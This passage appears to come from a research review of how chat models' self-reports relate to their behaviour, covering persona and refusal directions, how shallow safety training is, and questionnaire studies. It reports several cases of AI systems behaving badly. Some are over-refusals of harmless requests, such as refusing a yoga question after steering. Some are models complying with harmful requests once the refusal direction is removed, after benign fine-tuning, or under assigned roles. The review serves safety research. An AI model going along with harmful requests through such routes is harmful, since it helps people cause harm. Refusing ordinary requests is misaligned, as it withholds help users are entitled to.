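| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

With the template in place, adding the vector raised disclaimers by 21 points on average, and subtracting it lowered them by 15.6. On plain text, adding the vector raised disclaimers to at least the level the template produces. Maczan concludes that the template acts inside the model like a fixed vector. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the vector also raised disclaimers when the template was already there. The vector can evidently produce disclaimers, but the template might produce them in another way. A better test would measure how far the template moves the activations along the vector's direction, then cancel exactly that movement.

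As a control, a random vector of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, however, it reduced disclaimers by 25 points, while subtracting the real vector reduced them by only 10, so the drop in Qwen is not evidence that this particular direction matters. The 30-point increase from adding the real vector is better evidence, since the random vector lowered disclaimers. Maczan has no explanation for the random vector's large effect in Qwen.

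Adding random vectors can degrade a model's answers. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) added 50 random vectors, one at a time, to a smaller Qwen model, and the variety of words in its answers fell by about a third. Repeating Maczan's control with many random vectors would show whether the one used in Qwen was unusual.

Maczan also compared the three conditions inside all eight pairs. Averaging the middle-layer activations gives one point per condition: b for the base model, n for the chat model on plain text and c for the chat model with the template. The position of n along the line from b to c is

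(n − b)·(c − b) / ‖c − b‖²

which is 0 at b and 1 at c. If b = (0, 0), c = (10, 0) and n = (3.8, 5), the position is 0.38, and the 5 has no effect because it is perpendicular to the line. The actual average was also 0.38, and n fell between the other two points in every pair.

This number covers everything that differs between the conditions, including topic and style, so it is weak evidence about disclaimers in particular. In the models' answers, the plain-text condition was 59 percent of the way from base to template for disclaimers but outside that range for experiential statements, so a single position on a line can't account for both. Maczan's other measurements support this conclusion. The directions for the two voices had cosines of only 0.17 to 0.44, and subtracting the disclaimer direction mostly left experiential statements unchanged.

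### Disclaimer latents and ordinary tasks

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen came closer to testing whether a component linked to self-description also affects other work. In Qwen3 1.7B, they studied a latent labeled as an AI self-disclaimer because it was most active on such text. The unsteered model gave disclaimers in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. Strong steering in either direction lowered that rate. At one positive strength, the rate was 34.4 percent and the model talked about contemplation instead, often repetitively. The label therefore describes when the latent is active better than what it does.

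Suppressing this latent at moderate strength left recipes and instructions for changing a tire intact. But when the researchers suppressed it together with two others, for philosophy of mind and for wonder, 7 of 72 answers had the layout of a recipe but were filled with meaningless codes. The same thing happened in 6 of 2,400 answers under random vectors that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. Suppressing five other sets of three latents, matched for size, produced no such answers in 360 attempts.

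So the latents behind this model's talk about itself also seem to support ordinary writing. But the test shows a loss of competence under strong interference, which is different from a change in values or choices.

### Recognizing its own text

Another kind of self-report is a model's claim to have written something. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared such claims with a response that the model gives without being asked. They measured *entropy*, the uncertainty of the model's prediction for the next token:

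H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all probability to one token and 0.69 when it splits probability evenly between two. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct processed answers that it and four other chat models had generated for the same 20 prompts. Its entropy was clearly lower on its own answers, most of all when they appeared in the assistant's turn. The base model showed no such difference, and the format affected it only modestly.

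The effect's dependence on the chat template changed during the post-training of OLMo 3 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage. Training on worked examples produced the effect only in the assistant's turn, and training on preferences then extended it to the user's turn and to plain text. A behavior may therefore depend on the template at one stage of training but not at another.

The researchers also asked Llama whether the opening of its answer had been *prefilled*, meaning written by someone else. The model often answered correctly, apparently by comparing the answer with a topic it had settled on while reading the question. The researchers could reverse its verdict by replacing the stored information about the question, even after the answer was finished. The part of this change along the model's representations of entropy and surprise had no effect on the verdict, while the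 rest reproduced the whole effect.

The model's explicit report and its unprompted response therefore use different mechanisms, although both seem to involve recognizing its own writing. This is good evidence for separate pathways in this case, but the two tasks may not test the same thing, since one depends on whether the words are surprising and the other on whether the topic is the intended one.

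*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) then tested which texts the same Llama model would claim as its own while playing different characters. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, then judged whether it had written each summary, both as each persona and as the default Assistant. Every persona claimed its own summaries more readily than any other persona did, with an average probability of 0.78. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. But it also claimed the base model's summaries about as readily as its own, so "I wrote this" seems to mean something closer to "I could have written this".

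For distinctive personas such as the pirate, the best predictor of a claim was how far the persona's entropy on the text fell below the Assistant's. G. also tried other personas in place of the Assistant as the reference point. The Assistant ranked among the best three of 23 reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive personas. No reference point worked comparably well for the Assistant itself. The base model was an obvious candidate, but it ranked between 11th and 19th for the Assistant and the personas closest to it.

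Steering along a direction related to entropy could make the model claim to have written nearly every summary, including those written by people, or almost none. This changed how readily it claimed authorship without making its claims more accurate. Neither study tested whether the components behind these claims also affect advice, choices or performance on tasks. The studies therefore show how the Assistant is involved in one kind of self-report, but not whether it connects what the model says about itself to what it does.

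### Identity, manner and harmful replies

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for parts of the Assistant inside Gemma 3 4B. They compared the default Assistant with four role-play personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories. After filtering, they found 15 latents across three layers that made other speakers more like the Assistant when used for steering.

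Six of the 15 latents changed a persona's manner but not its identity. For example, one made personas comfort the user, and another made them keep offering help. Five others changed what a persona said it was, usually by making it describe itself as artificial. This suggests that self-identification and some assistant-like behavior have partly separate components, though one of the five identity latents also turned personas into an overeager Assistant.

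Role-play does not switch these latents off. The latent for comforting the user was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples from every persona, and an early latent for being a language model was active in 47 to 99 percent, depending on the persona. So the model can speak as a dog while still representing itself, at some level, as an AI. None of the random directions that had a consistent effect made speakers more like the Assistant. But the researchers judged only short conversational replies under strong steering, so their results concern tone and helpfulness. They did not test honesty or performance on tasks.

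A broader direction affects both identity and harmful conduct. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three chat models as they played up to 275 roles. They found the direction by subtracting the average activation for these roles from the average for the default Assistant. When the researchers steered the models away from the Assistant, the models more often stopped identifying as an AI. Qwen3 32B, told to act as an economist, normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered, it said it was born in São Paulo.

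Without steering, harmful requests that assigned the models a role succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time. Steering towards the Assistant lowered this rate, and steering away raised it slightly. Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, *activation capping*, which raises the activation to a chosen threshold on the axis only when it falls below that threshold. If the threshold is 5 and the activation is at 3, capping adds 2. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

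This is the clearest case among these studies of one direction that changes both self-identification and conduct. But both tests measured how readily a model takes on an assigned role, and a model that says "I am a language model" is not reporting its values. The direction is also an average over many roles, so it could combine separate components for identity and for harm, like the two-part vector in the earlier example. It varies with language too. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) reports cosines from 0.38 to 0.91 between the English axis and those for 30 other languages in Qwen3 32B.

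A character's distance from the Assistant also leaves much of its behavior unexplained. When the model gave a first reply in different roles, the reply's position on the axis had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model then answered a harmful question. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers.

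## Safety training and the first words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat for instructions on breaking into someone's house. The model answered that it could not fulfill the request and that doing so was not within its programming. This reply both withholds the instructions and makes a claim about the model. Safety training that makes replies more likely to open this way could therefore change a model's behavior and its self-description in the same few words, while leaving its behavior elsewhere mostly unchanged.

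Whether that happens depends on what safety training changes. Researchers often call its effects "shallow", but they use the word in three senses.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

Training is shallow in *tokens* if it changes the model's predictions mostly at the start of a reply. It is shallow in *layers* if the changes that matter are in the layers near the model's output. It is shallow in *directions* if those changes use only a few of the thousands of directions in activation space.

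None of these properties implies another. A change in the middle of the network might affect only the first word of a reply, for example if it responds only to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it might use many directions to handle different kinds of request. A change in the last layer that makes swear words rarer works at every position in a reply, and it may need many directions if it also makes hundreds of unrelated words rarer. A single vector in a middle layer can act on every token, as the risk vector in Gemma 3 did.

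Layer depth may matter most for self-report, since hidden preferences in Qwen were reportable only when training stored them in early enough layers. Most of the evidence on safety training, however, concerns tokens rather than layers.

### Measuring the difference token by token

Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and had a base model and its safety-trained version read the same text. At each position k in the answer, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

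D(k) = sum over all tokens v of p_aligned(v) × ln(p_aligned(v) ÷ p_base(v))

Both probabilities depend on the request and on the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. D(k) is the KL divergence used in the Gemma experiments, calculated separately for each position.

The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that the next token can only begin a refusal or go along with the request.

| Position in the harmful answer | Chance of refusing, aligned model | Chance of refusing, base model | D(k) |
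|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The first value is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8) = 1.15. By position 20, the two models make almost the same predictions, so training has taught this aligned model very little about stopping once an answer has gone wrong.

Two real models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, showed the same pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. Their replies to the harmful requests also had very uniform openings. Llama began 96.1 percent of them with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

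Qi and colleagues then started the base models' replies with the first words of a refusal. The share of base Llama's answers that were harmful fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the wording. Pretraining had evidently taught the model how to continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to make it start one.

Another experiment tested whether the opening tokens matter for keeping a model safe. Ordinary training on summarizing conversations raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. With a penalty that kept predictions close to the original ones, mainly for the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2 percent, and the model learned to summarize almost as well. This is stronger evidence than the divergence alone because the researchers intervened on the opening tokens and safety changed.

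The divergence also includes changes unrelated to safety. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens that a base model favored more than an aligned one did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The count was higher for harmful requests, but it fell during replies to harmless requests too, from about 30 to 25. So some of the early difference probably reflects how a chat model begins any answer.

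### Why training changes the opening most

Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to *gradient concentration*. They argue that the training signal is strong for early tokens, which influence every later prediction, and weakens later in the reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of replies and 0.5 later. But a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a stronger signal from early tokens doesn't by itself explain why the model's predictions change mainly there.

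Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a more specific reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A language model tends to keep a reply consistent with what it has already written, which they call *autoregressive consistency*. A base model already gives "request" a high probability after "I cannot fulfill your", so training on that word changes the model little.

If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to that token's score is p − 1. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.2 and a later word 0.98. The gradients are −0.8 and −0.02, so training pushes 40 times harder on the first word's score. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions with respect to the weights is smaller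 than C√(2ε), where C is an upper limit on how strongly the token scores respond to the weights.

Lyu and colleagues' measurements support the idea less strongly than the proof might suggest. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, but only to around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound equals C, so it imposes no restriction. The researchers point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, and present the result as a softer version of their assumption. On that reading, training should still affect later tokens, but less than earlier ones.

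Consistency with the words already written could also connect a model's behavior with its self-description. A model that has begun "I cannot" is likely to go on with reasons that fit, including claims about its principles or programming. The opening would then cause both the refusal and the self-description, and the two would agree even if the network had no lasting representation of itself as cautious. None of the experiments on consistency tested this.

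Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100.

### A decision written before the reply

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use shallowness in *ShallowDefend*. Their models first write an assessment of what the user wants, then a line that reads either "comply" or "refuse", and only then the reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when this line is correct for the conversation and a reply follows it. The reward does not depend on the reply's content.

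They tested the method on conversations that approach a harmful request over several turns. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies 59.9 percent of the time originally, 66.3 percent with instructions to use the new format, and 90.4 percent after training. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 46.1, 71.8 and 93.4 percent. But the models also refused more harmless requests. On one test, the refusal rate for such requests rose from 10.0 to 20.4 percent in Llama and from 7.2 to 26.4 percent in Qwen.

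The researchers compared the models before and after this training, using the same instructions. The divergence now extended through the assessment and peaked near the decision line, rather than at the first tokens, before fading. Changing the decision line made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the change. Training a model to write the assessment without a decision line reduced safety more than any other change they tried.

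The decision line is close to a self-report, since the model states what it is about to do. But the line matches the reply largely because the model reads it before writing the reply, so the statement helps cause the behavior. In the grounded reports that Atkinson and colleagues describe, the process that produces the behavior also causes the report. The decision line also covers only one request, so a model could write "refuse" correctly every time and still describe its general character inaccurately.

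### One refusal direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), provides the best-known evidence that safety training relies on very few directions in a model's activations. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, using the template tokens that follow the request. The models rarely refused harmful requests when this direction was removed from their activations, and they refused harmless ones when it was added. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga and gave the reason that yoga could be dangerous.

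Arditi and colleagues found this direction in the first 80 percent of layers. They excluded later layers because a direction close to the output might only block words such as "I" or "As" that open a refusal. The direction was also active in the four base models they checked when those models read harmful requests, so safety training seems to have connected refusal to something the models already represented.

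The paper's scoring method shows how closely refusing and self-description can overlap. One of its two scores counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase, such as "As an AI". A model that began "As an AI" and then gave full instructions would have counted as refusing. For the other score, a separate model judged whether the reply was safe, which avoids this problem.

Later work found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions with separate effects.

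*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those in which the model says it lacks an ability or needs more information. The directions for these refusals differed, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core set of latents, while other latents shape their style. This explanation would fit the Gemma results, where different latents could each push the model towards refusing. It also suggests how a model's description of itself could change while its action stays the same. "I can't do that" and "I won't do that" withhold the same help but make different claims about the model, and the latents for style might determine which one it says.

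Safety also doesn't seem to have its own separate region of activation space. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which switching off certain neurons made models both less safe and worse at reasoning. In two Qwen models, Zhu's team found that the direction for correct reasoning pointed slightly against the direction for refusing, with an average cosine of about −0.13 in the layers they focused on. Training that improves reasoning could therefore weaken refusal as a side effect.

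*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how sensitive a model's answers were to small changes in its weights. A single direction accounted for 49 percent of this sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27 percent for science questions. Training the model on 100 ordinary instructions then made refusals much rarer. It also made them 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one MLP matrix of the last layer, compared with about 1.2 times for science questions.

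Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activation from the model before this training into the model after it, at the first token of the reply. This restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusal words. But the model computes its next-token scores directly from that activation, so copying it would restore most of the preference wherever in the network the damage occurred. The sensitivity measurements are better evidence that the late layers are involved. The copying experiment also covers only the first token, so it can't show how far the damage extends into a reply.

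### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

After the additional training in Guo and colleagues' experiment, the refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the compliance signal grew more. A model may therefore still detect that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Zhu and colleagues tested this possibility with two probes.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. Afterwards, the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled roughly doubled, from 10.0 to 20.3 percent in the smaller model and from 13.3 to 25.3 percent in the larger. The researchers then trained two probes at every layer, one to distinguish 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones and another to predict which of the harmful requests the model would refuse.

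The recognition probe was right about 98 percent of the time in both models, before and after the training. After the training, the decision probe's accuracy fell to that of always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognize harm but no longer act on it.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is good, though the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probe may rely partly on topic or style. The evidence for the second half is weaker. The original 3B model refused about 91 percent of the harmful requests, so a probe that always predicted refusal would be right about that often. At the layer where the decision probe first beat this baseline, it scored 92.3 percent against 91.7, a difference of about two requests, so a fall from that lead is not much of a collapse. The models still refused about 75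 to 80 percent of the requests in the paper's results, although its introduction describes the refusal rate as dropping to chance.

The decision may also have moved to a later point. After the training, the 3B model wrote out its reasoning before answering in 46 percent of its replies to harmful requests, and the 7B model did so in 60 percent. About 40 percent of those replies were harmful, compared with 2 to 4 percent of the others. The probe read the activations at the end of the request, before any of this reasoning. If the model decides what to do while reasoning, the activations at that point would contain little information about the decision. A 14B model fits this explanation, because it almost never wrote out its reasoning after the same kind of training, and its decision probe became slightly more accurate.

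The reasoning gives more direct evidence that a model can recognize that a request is harmful and still help with it. In 67 percent of the harmful replies that included reasoning, the model mentioned safety or ethical concerns before helping.

Zhu and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty on movement along the refusal direction. Harmful replies returned to about their original rates in both models, but for different reasons. The 3B model now reasoned before every reply, and only 10 percent of those replies were harmful. The 7B model reasoned much less often, and when it did, its replies were about as likely to be harmful as before. The same kind of penalty thus changed how one model acted after reasoning and how often the other reasoned, so the direction may not simply represent a decision to refuse.

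Models also seem to keep recognizing harm well into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn partway through replies and read the activations there. Harmful and harmless replies were easier to tell apart the further the reply had gone, and much easier to tell apart at these tokens than at ordinary words. A model that continues a harmful answer may therefore still recognize the harm.

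### Asking a model what it would refuse

Almost none of these studies measured both self-report and refusal. They recorded whether replies were harmful, how they began and what probes could detect. It is therefore still an inference that a change in opening words alters both a model's conduct and its self-description while leaving later conduct unchanged. Researchers could test part of this by calculating D(k) over answers to questions about the model's values. If the divergence were large for "As an AI" and small for the claims that followed, safety training would have changed how the model introduces itself more than what it says about its values.

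Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B Instruct and asked the edited model which of five requests it should accept. It gave the same answer as the original model, which was to accept two and reject three, although it now rarely refused anything. Its reasons had become incoherent. For example, its reason for rejecting a request for instructions on making a weapon was that this was "a factual question".

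If one direction controlled both refusing and the model's description of its refusals, the edited model should have reported that it would accept more requests. Its answer looks more like the stored belief that Morris and Plunkett warn about, which stays the same when the behavior changes. But this is a single answer from one model, and the question was about what the model *should* accept. The model could have answered by judging the requests, without using any belief about itself. In that case, the answer would depend on recognizing harm, an ability that removing the refusal direction may have left intact.

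## Questionnaires compared with what chat models do

Asking one edited model which requests it should accept is a very small test of self-report. Psychologists give people questionnaires with dozens of items and compare the scores with what those people do. Several teams have now done the same with chat models, and one also steered the models to see what connects their scores to their behavior.

### Self-reported traits before and after instruction tuning

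Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave two questionnaires written for people to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, all with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). The other measures self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, with different system prompts and amounts of randomness.

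The instruction-tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not change significantly. The direction of the changes is clearer than their size, because the regression uses trait scores to predict whether a model is instruction-tuned. The coefficient of 1.48 for openness means that one extra standard deviation of openness multiplies the odds that a model is instruction-tuned by e^1.48, or about 4.4. The paper instead interprets its coefficients as the sizes of the changes, for example about 1.5 standard deviations for openness.

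Variability in the answers also fell significantly for five of the six traits, by 40 to 45 percent according to the paper's introduction and by 60 to 66 percent according to a figure caption. In the tuned models, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism, mostly as it does in people. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were clearly linked to self-regulation.

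Such an orderly profile might come from a tendency to give socially desirable answers, which work cited by Han and colleagues has found in chat models. A model that always answered this way would score well on every favorable trait at once. Post-training could teach this habit without changing what the model does in other tasks. The study can't test that possibility because only the instruction-tuned models did the behavioral tasks.

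### Five measures of behavior

Twelve instruction-tuned models did those tasks, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the Columbia Card Task, a model was told that good cards earn points and bad ones carry a penalty, then chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. In a test of bias, it matched names typical of different social groups with words like "good" and "bad". In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then received the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

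In the last task, the model answered factual questions, half of them involving invented entities, and rated its confidence when it answered and again when it reviewed its answer. The researchers measured honesty in two ways, by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy and by comparing the two ratings with each other.

Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction psychologists expect in people, close to the 50 percent that chance would give. Qwen3 235B matched the human direction in 82 percent of cases and was the only model clearly above chance.

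These figures are weaker evidence of a gap than they seem. For each model, the analysis tested whether runs with a higher trait score also showed more of the behavior, but the runs differed only in prompt wording, sampling settings and chance. Instruction tuning makes self-reports steadier, so the scores had little variation that could predict behavior. The study's standard for alignment, that a link run in the same direction as in humans, is also odd for a model. If a model resisted users' opinions more whenever it called itself more agreeable, its self-report would be informative about its behavior, but the link would count as misaligned.

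Persona prompts avoid the problem of low variation, because they change self-reports a great deal. Prompts describing an agreeable character raised self-reported agreeableness, with coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4 across three styles of prompt. The same prompts' coefficients for sycophancy were between −0.05 and 0.32, and most were not significant. Prompts describing a self-controlled character raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on the card game. The comparison still assumes that an agreeable character would give in to users and a self-controlled one would turn fewer cards, as human studies suggest.

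### Questions about one particular behavior

Broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared the Big Five with narrower questions based on the *theory of planned behavior*, which predicts an action from a person's intention to do it in a particular setting. One such question is whether a model intends to turn cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it is cautious in general.

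They tested 11 models, sometimes asking the questions in the same conversation as the task and sometimes in a separate one. The table shows the average correlation between self-report and behavior within each model.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

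Big Five scores barely predicted behavior, even in the same conversation. Their strongest correlations with honesty, sycophancy and the card game were 0.06 to 0.07.

The sycophancy result shows how a questionnaire can create the agreement between self-reports and behavior that it is used to measure. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in the two settings (correlation 0.59), but their sycophantic behavior in one setting was unrelated to their behavior in the other (−0.02). Having the questions and answers in the conversation evidently changed what the models did next. Similarly, the written decision line in *ShallowDefend* matches the reply largely because the model reads that line first.

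For implicit bias, the more strongly a model stated its intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its associations were, and this link was stable across settings. That stability suggests a common cause even though the link is negative, and the researchers attribute it to training that shaped both the stated intentions and the associations.

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B showed a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behavior when the two were measured in separate conversations. Persona prompts made self-reports more stable between conversations in 75 percent of model-task combinations, but they did not restore the link to behavior in any model that had lost it.

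### Advice that contradicts the stated tendency

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched their tests of self-report and behavior even more closely. They rewrote 155 items from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about the advice a model gives. They turned each statement into up to 16 dilemmas, each with one option that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. In one dilemma, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't yet checked their savings or work schedule.

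All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the dilemmas. Self-reports also often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in their advice. For several traits, the more an individual model agreed with a statement, the less its advice tended to follow it. Taubenfeld and colleagues advise treating these trends as a failure of self-reports to predict advice, not as a stable inverse relationship.

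Random variation in the models' advice can't explain why it didn't match their general statements. On dilemmas that divided people about evenly, a model recommended the same option in more than 90 percent of its 20 answers, on average.

The impulsiveness result is less serious than it first appears, though. The comparison used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 percent of people agreed, so recommending the impulsive option slightly more than half the time is not extreme. The instructions also limited the reply to two sentences and did not allow the model to recommend both options. A model that usually favors thinking before acting could still recommend acting quickly in many of these cases.

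### Nine ways to build a steering vector

The steering experiments on risk-taking by Kocielnik and colleagues, from October 2026, examine the models' internals as well as their outputs. Risk is a hard case even in people, whose scores on different risk questionnaires tend to agree but correlate only weakly with their behavior in risk games.

The researchers built nine vectors from four kinds of source. Most are the usual differences between averages.

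| Source | Vector | What it contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Command | Orders to take maximum risks in a game or to be extremely cautious |
| Task instructions | Intention | Statements of intent to follow a gain-seeking or a loss-averse strategy |
| Own choices | Average | Game situations in which the model itself would go far or stop early |
| Own choices | Probe | The same contrast, found with a trained classifier |
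| Risk descriptions | Areas of life | People who gamble, speculate or skydive and people who never would |
| Risk descriptions | Thrill-seeking | People who crave excitement and people who prefer routine |
| Risk descriptions | Persona | The model's own replies when told to be bold or to be cautious |
| Personality profiles | Phrases | Personality descriptions typical of risk-takers, without any mention of risk, and their opposites |
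| Personality profiles | Combination | Separate vectors for the Big Five traits, combined to match the same profile |

The behavioral tests were the card task and a balloon game. In the card task, the model is given the number of losing cards, the gain and the penalty, then states how many of the 32 cards it would turn. In the balloon game, each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. The model states in advance how many times it would pump.

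The two questionnaires differ in how closely they resemble the games. The Big Five Inventory never mentions risk, so the researchers combined its five scores into the profile typical of human risk-takers: high openness and extraversion, and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the other, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race.

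The researchers read the probabilities of the possible answers directly instead of letting the model write one. For the card task,

score = ln(probability of more than 16 cards ÷ probability of 16 or fewer)

The other tests use similar ratios. A vector's *swing* is the difference between the score in a run where it is added and the score in a run where it is subtracted. Suppose a model assigns a 50 percent probability to more than 16 cards when the vector is added and 25 percent when it is subtracted. The scores are ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0 and ln(0.25 ÷ 0.75) = −1.1, so the swing is 1.1.

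Some models respond more strongly than others to any vector, even a random one, so the researchers divided each swing by the standard deviation of the swings from random vectors in the same model and test. If that standard deviation is 0.1, a swing of 1.1 gives a score of 11. A vector passed the control if it scored above 3.5 in the intended direction.

### Effects on play and on self-report

The researchers tested each vector in small chat versions of Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5. The table gives each source's median effect in the same units as the threshold of 3.5.

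| Source of the vector | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five vectors from risk descriptions and personality profiles passed the control in 31 of 40 combinations of vector, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations with a game. The vectors from the models' own choices passed in all 16 combinations with the game they came from but barely affected the questionnaires. Only the task instructions affected both, passing in 11 of 16 combinations for behavior and 24 of 32 for self-report.

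Weak steering doesn't explain why the descriptions failed to affect play. At strengths up to eight times the standard strength, the descriptions' average effect on behavior stayed within the range produced by random vectors. The researchers also put the same texts in the system prompt, which typically moved the models about 11 times as much as standard steering did. Even then, a median of only 15 percent of the descriptions' total effect was on behavior, compared with 51 percent for the instructions. This fits what Han and colleagues found with persona prompts.

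The own-choice vectors are harder to interpret. When applied to the game they did not come from, they had only 7 percent of the effect of a vector built for that game. So they can't represent a general appetite for risk, and there is little reason to expect them to change answers to a questionnaire about skydiving.

These vectors might represent how good the odds are more than how much the model likes risk. The researchers built them by sorting game situations by how far the model would go, and a model will presumably turn more cards when fewer of them are bad. If the vectors do represent good odds, adding them would make the model turn more cards without changing its attitude to risk. The researchers did not separate these two possibilities.

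The balloon game score reflects only a small part of what the model might write, because only about 4 percent of the probability fell on valid answers. On DOSPERT, dividing by the effect of random vectors made the models' results less comparable instead of more, so the pooled figure of 33.4 is unreliable. Neither problem affects the basic contrast, which also appears in the card task and the Big Five Inventory.

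### Removing surface cues and shared directions

Only the task instructions affected both outputs, so the researchers checked whether the instructions did so through a shared attitude to risk. They built 12 vectors for surface features, such as the difference between "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards". Neither of those sentences mentions risk, but the vector from the pair changed card play more than the command to take maximum risks did, with a swing of 2.9 compared with 1.9.

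Subtracting the parts along these 12 directions left the instruction vectors with only 32 percent of their effect on behavior, the figure mentioned earlier. The own-choice vectors kept 74 percent. With other ways of averaging, the instruction vectors kept 14 to 17 percent, and what remained did not pass the control at any strength. About two-thirds of the instruction vectors' effect on self-report remained.

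This test may be too strict, because turning more cards in the card task means taking more risk. Removing the idea of a large quantity therefore removes part of the instructed behavior, and the researchers acknowledge that such cues may express part of the intended strategy. But if the vector had also represented a general preference for risk, more of its effect on play should have remained.

They also tested whether the vectors that change play depend on their overlap with the vectors that change self-report. Removing the self-report directions from the play vectors left 97 percent of the instructions' effect on behavior and 92 percent of the own-choice effect. Removing the behavior directions from the instruction vectors left their effect on self-report almost unchanged, at 102 percent of its original size.

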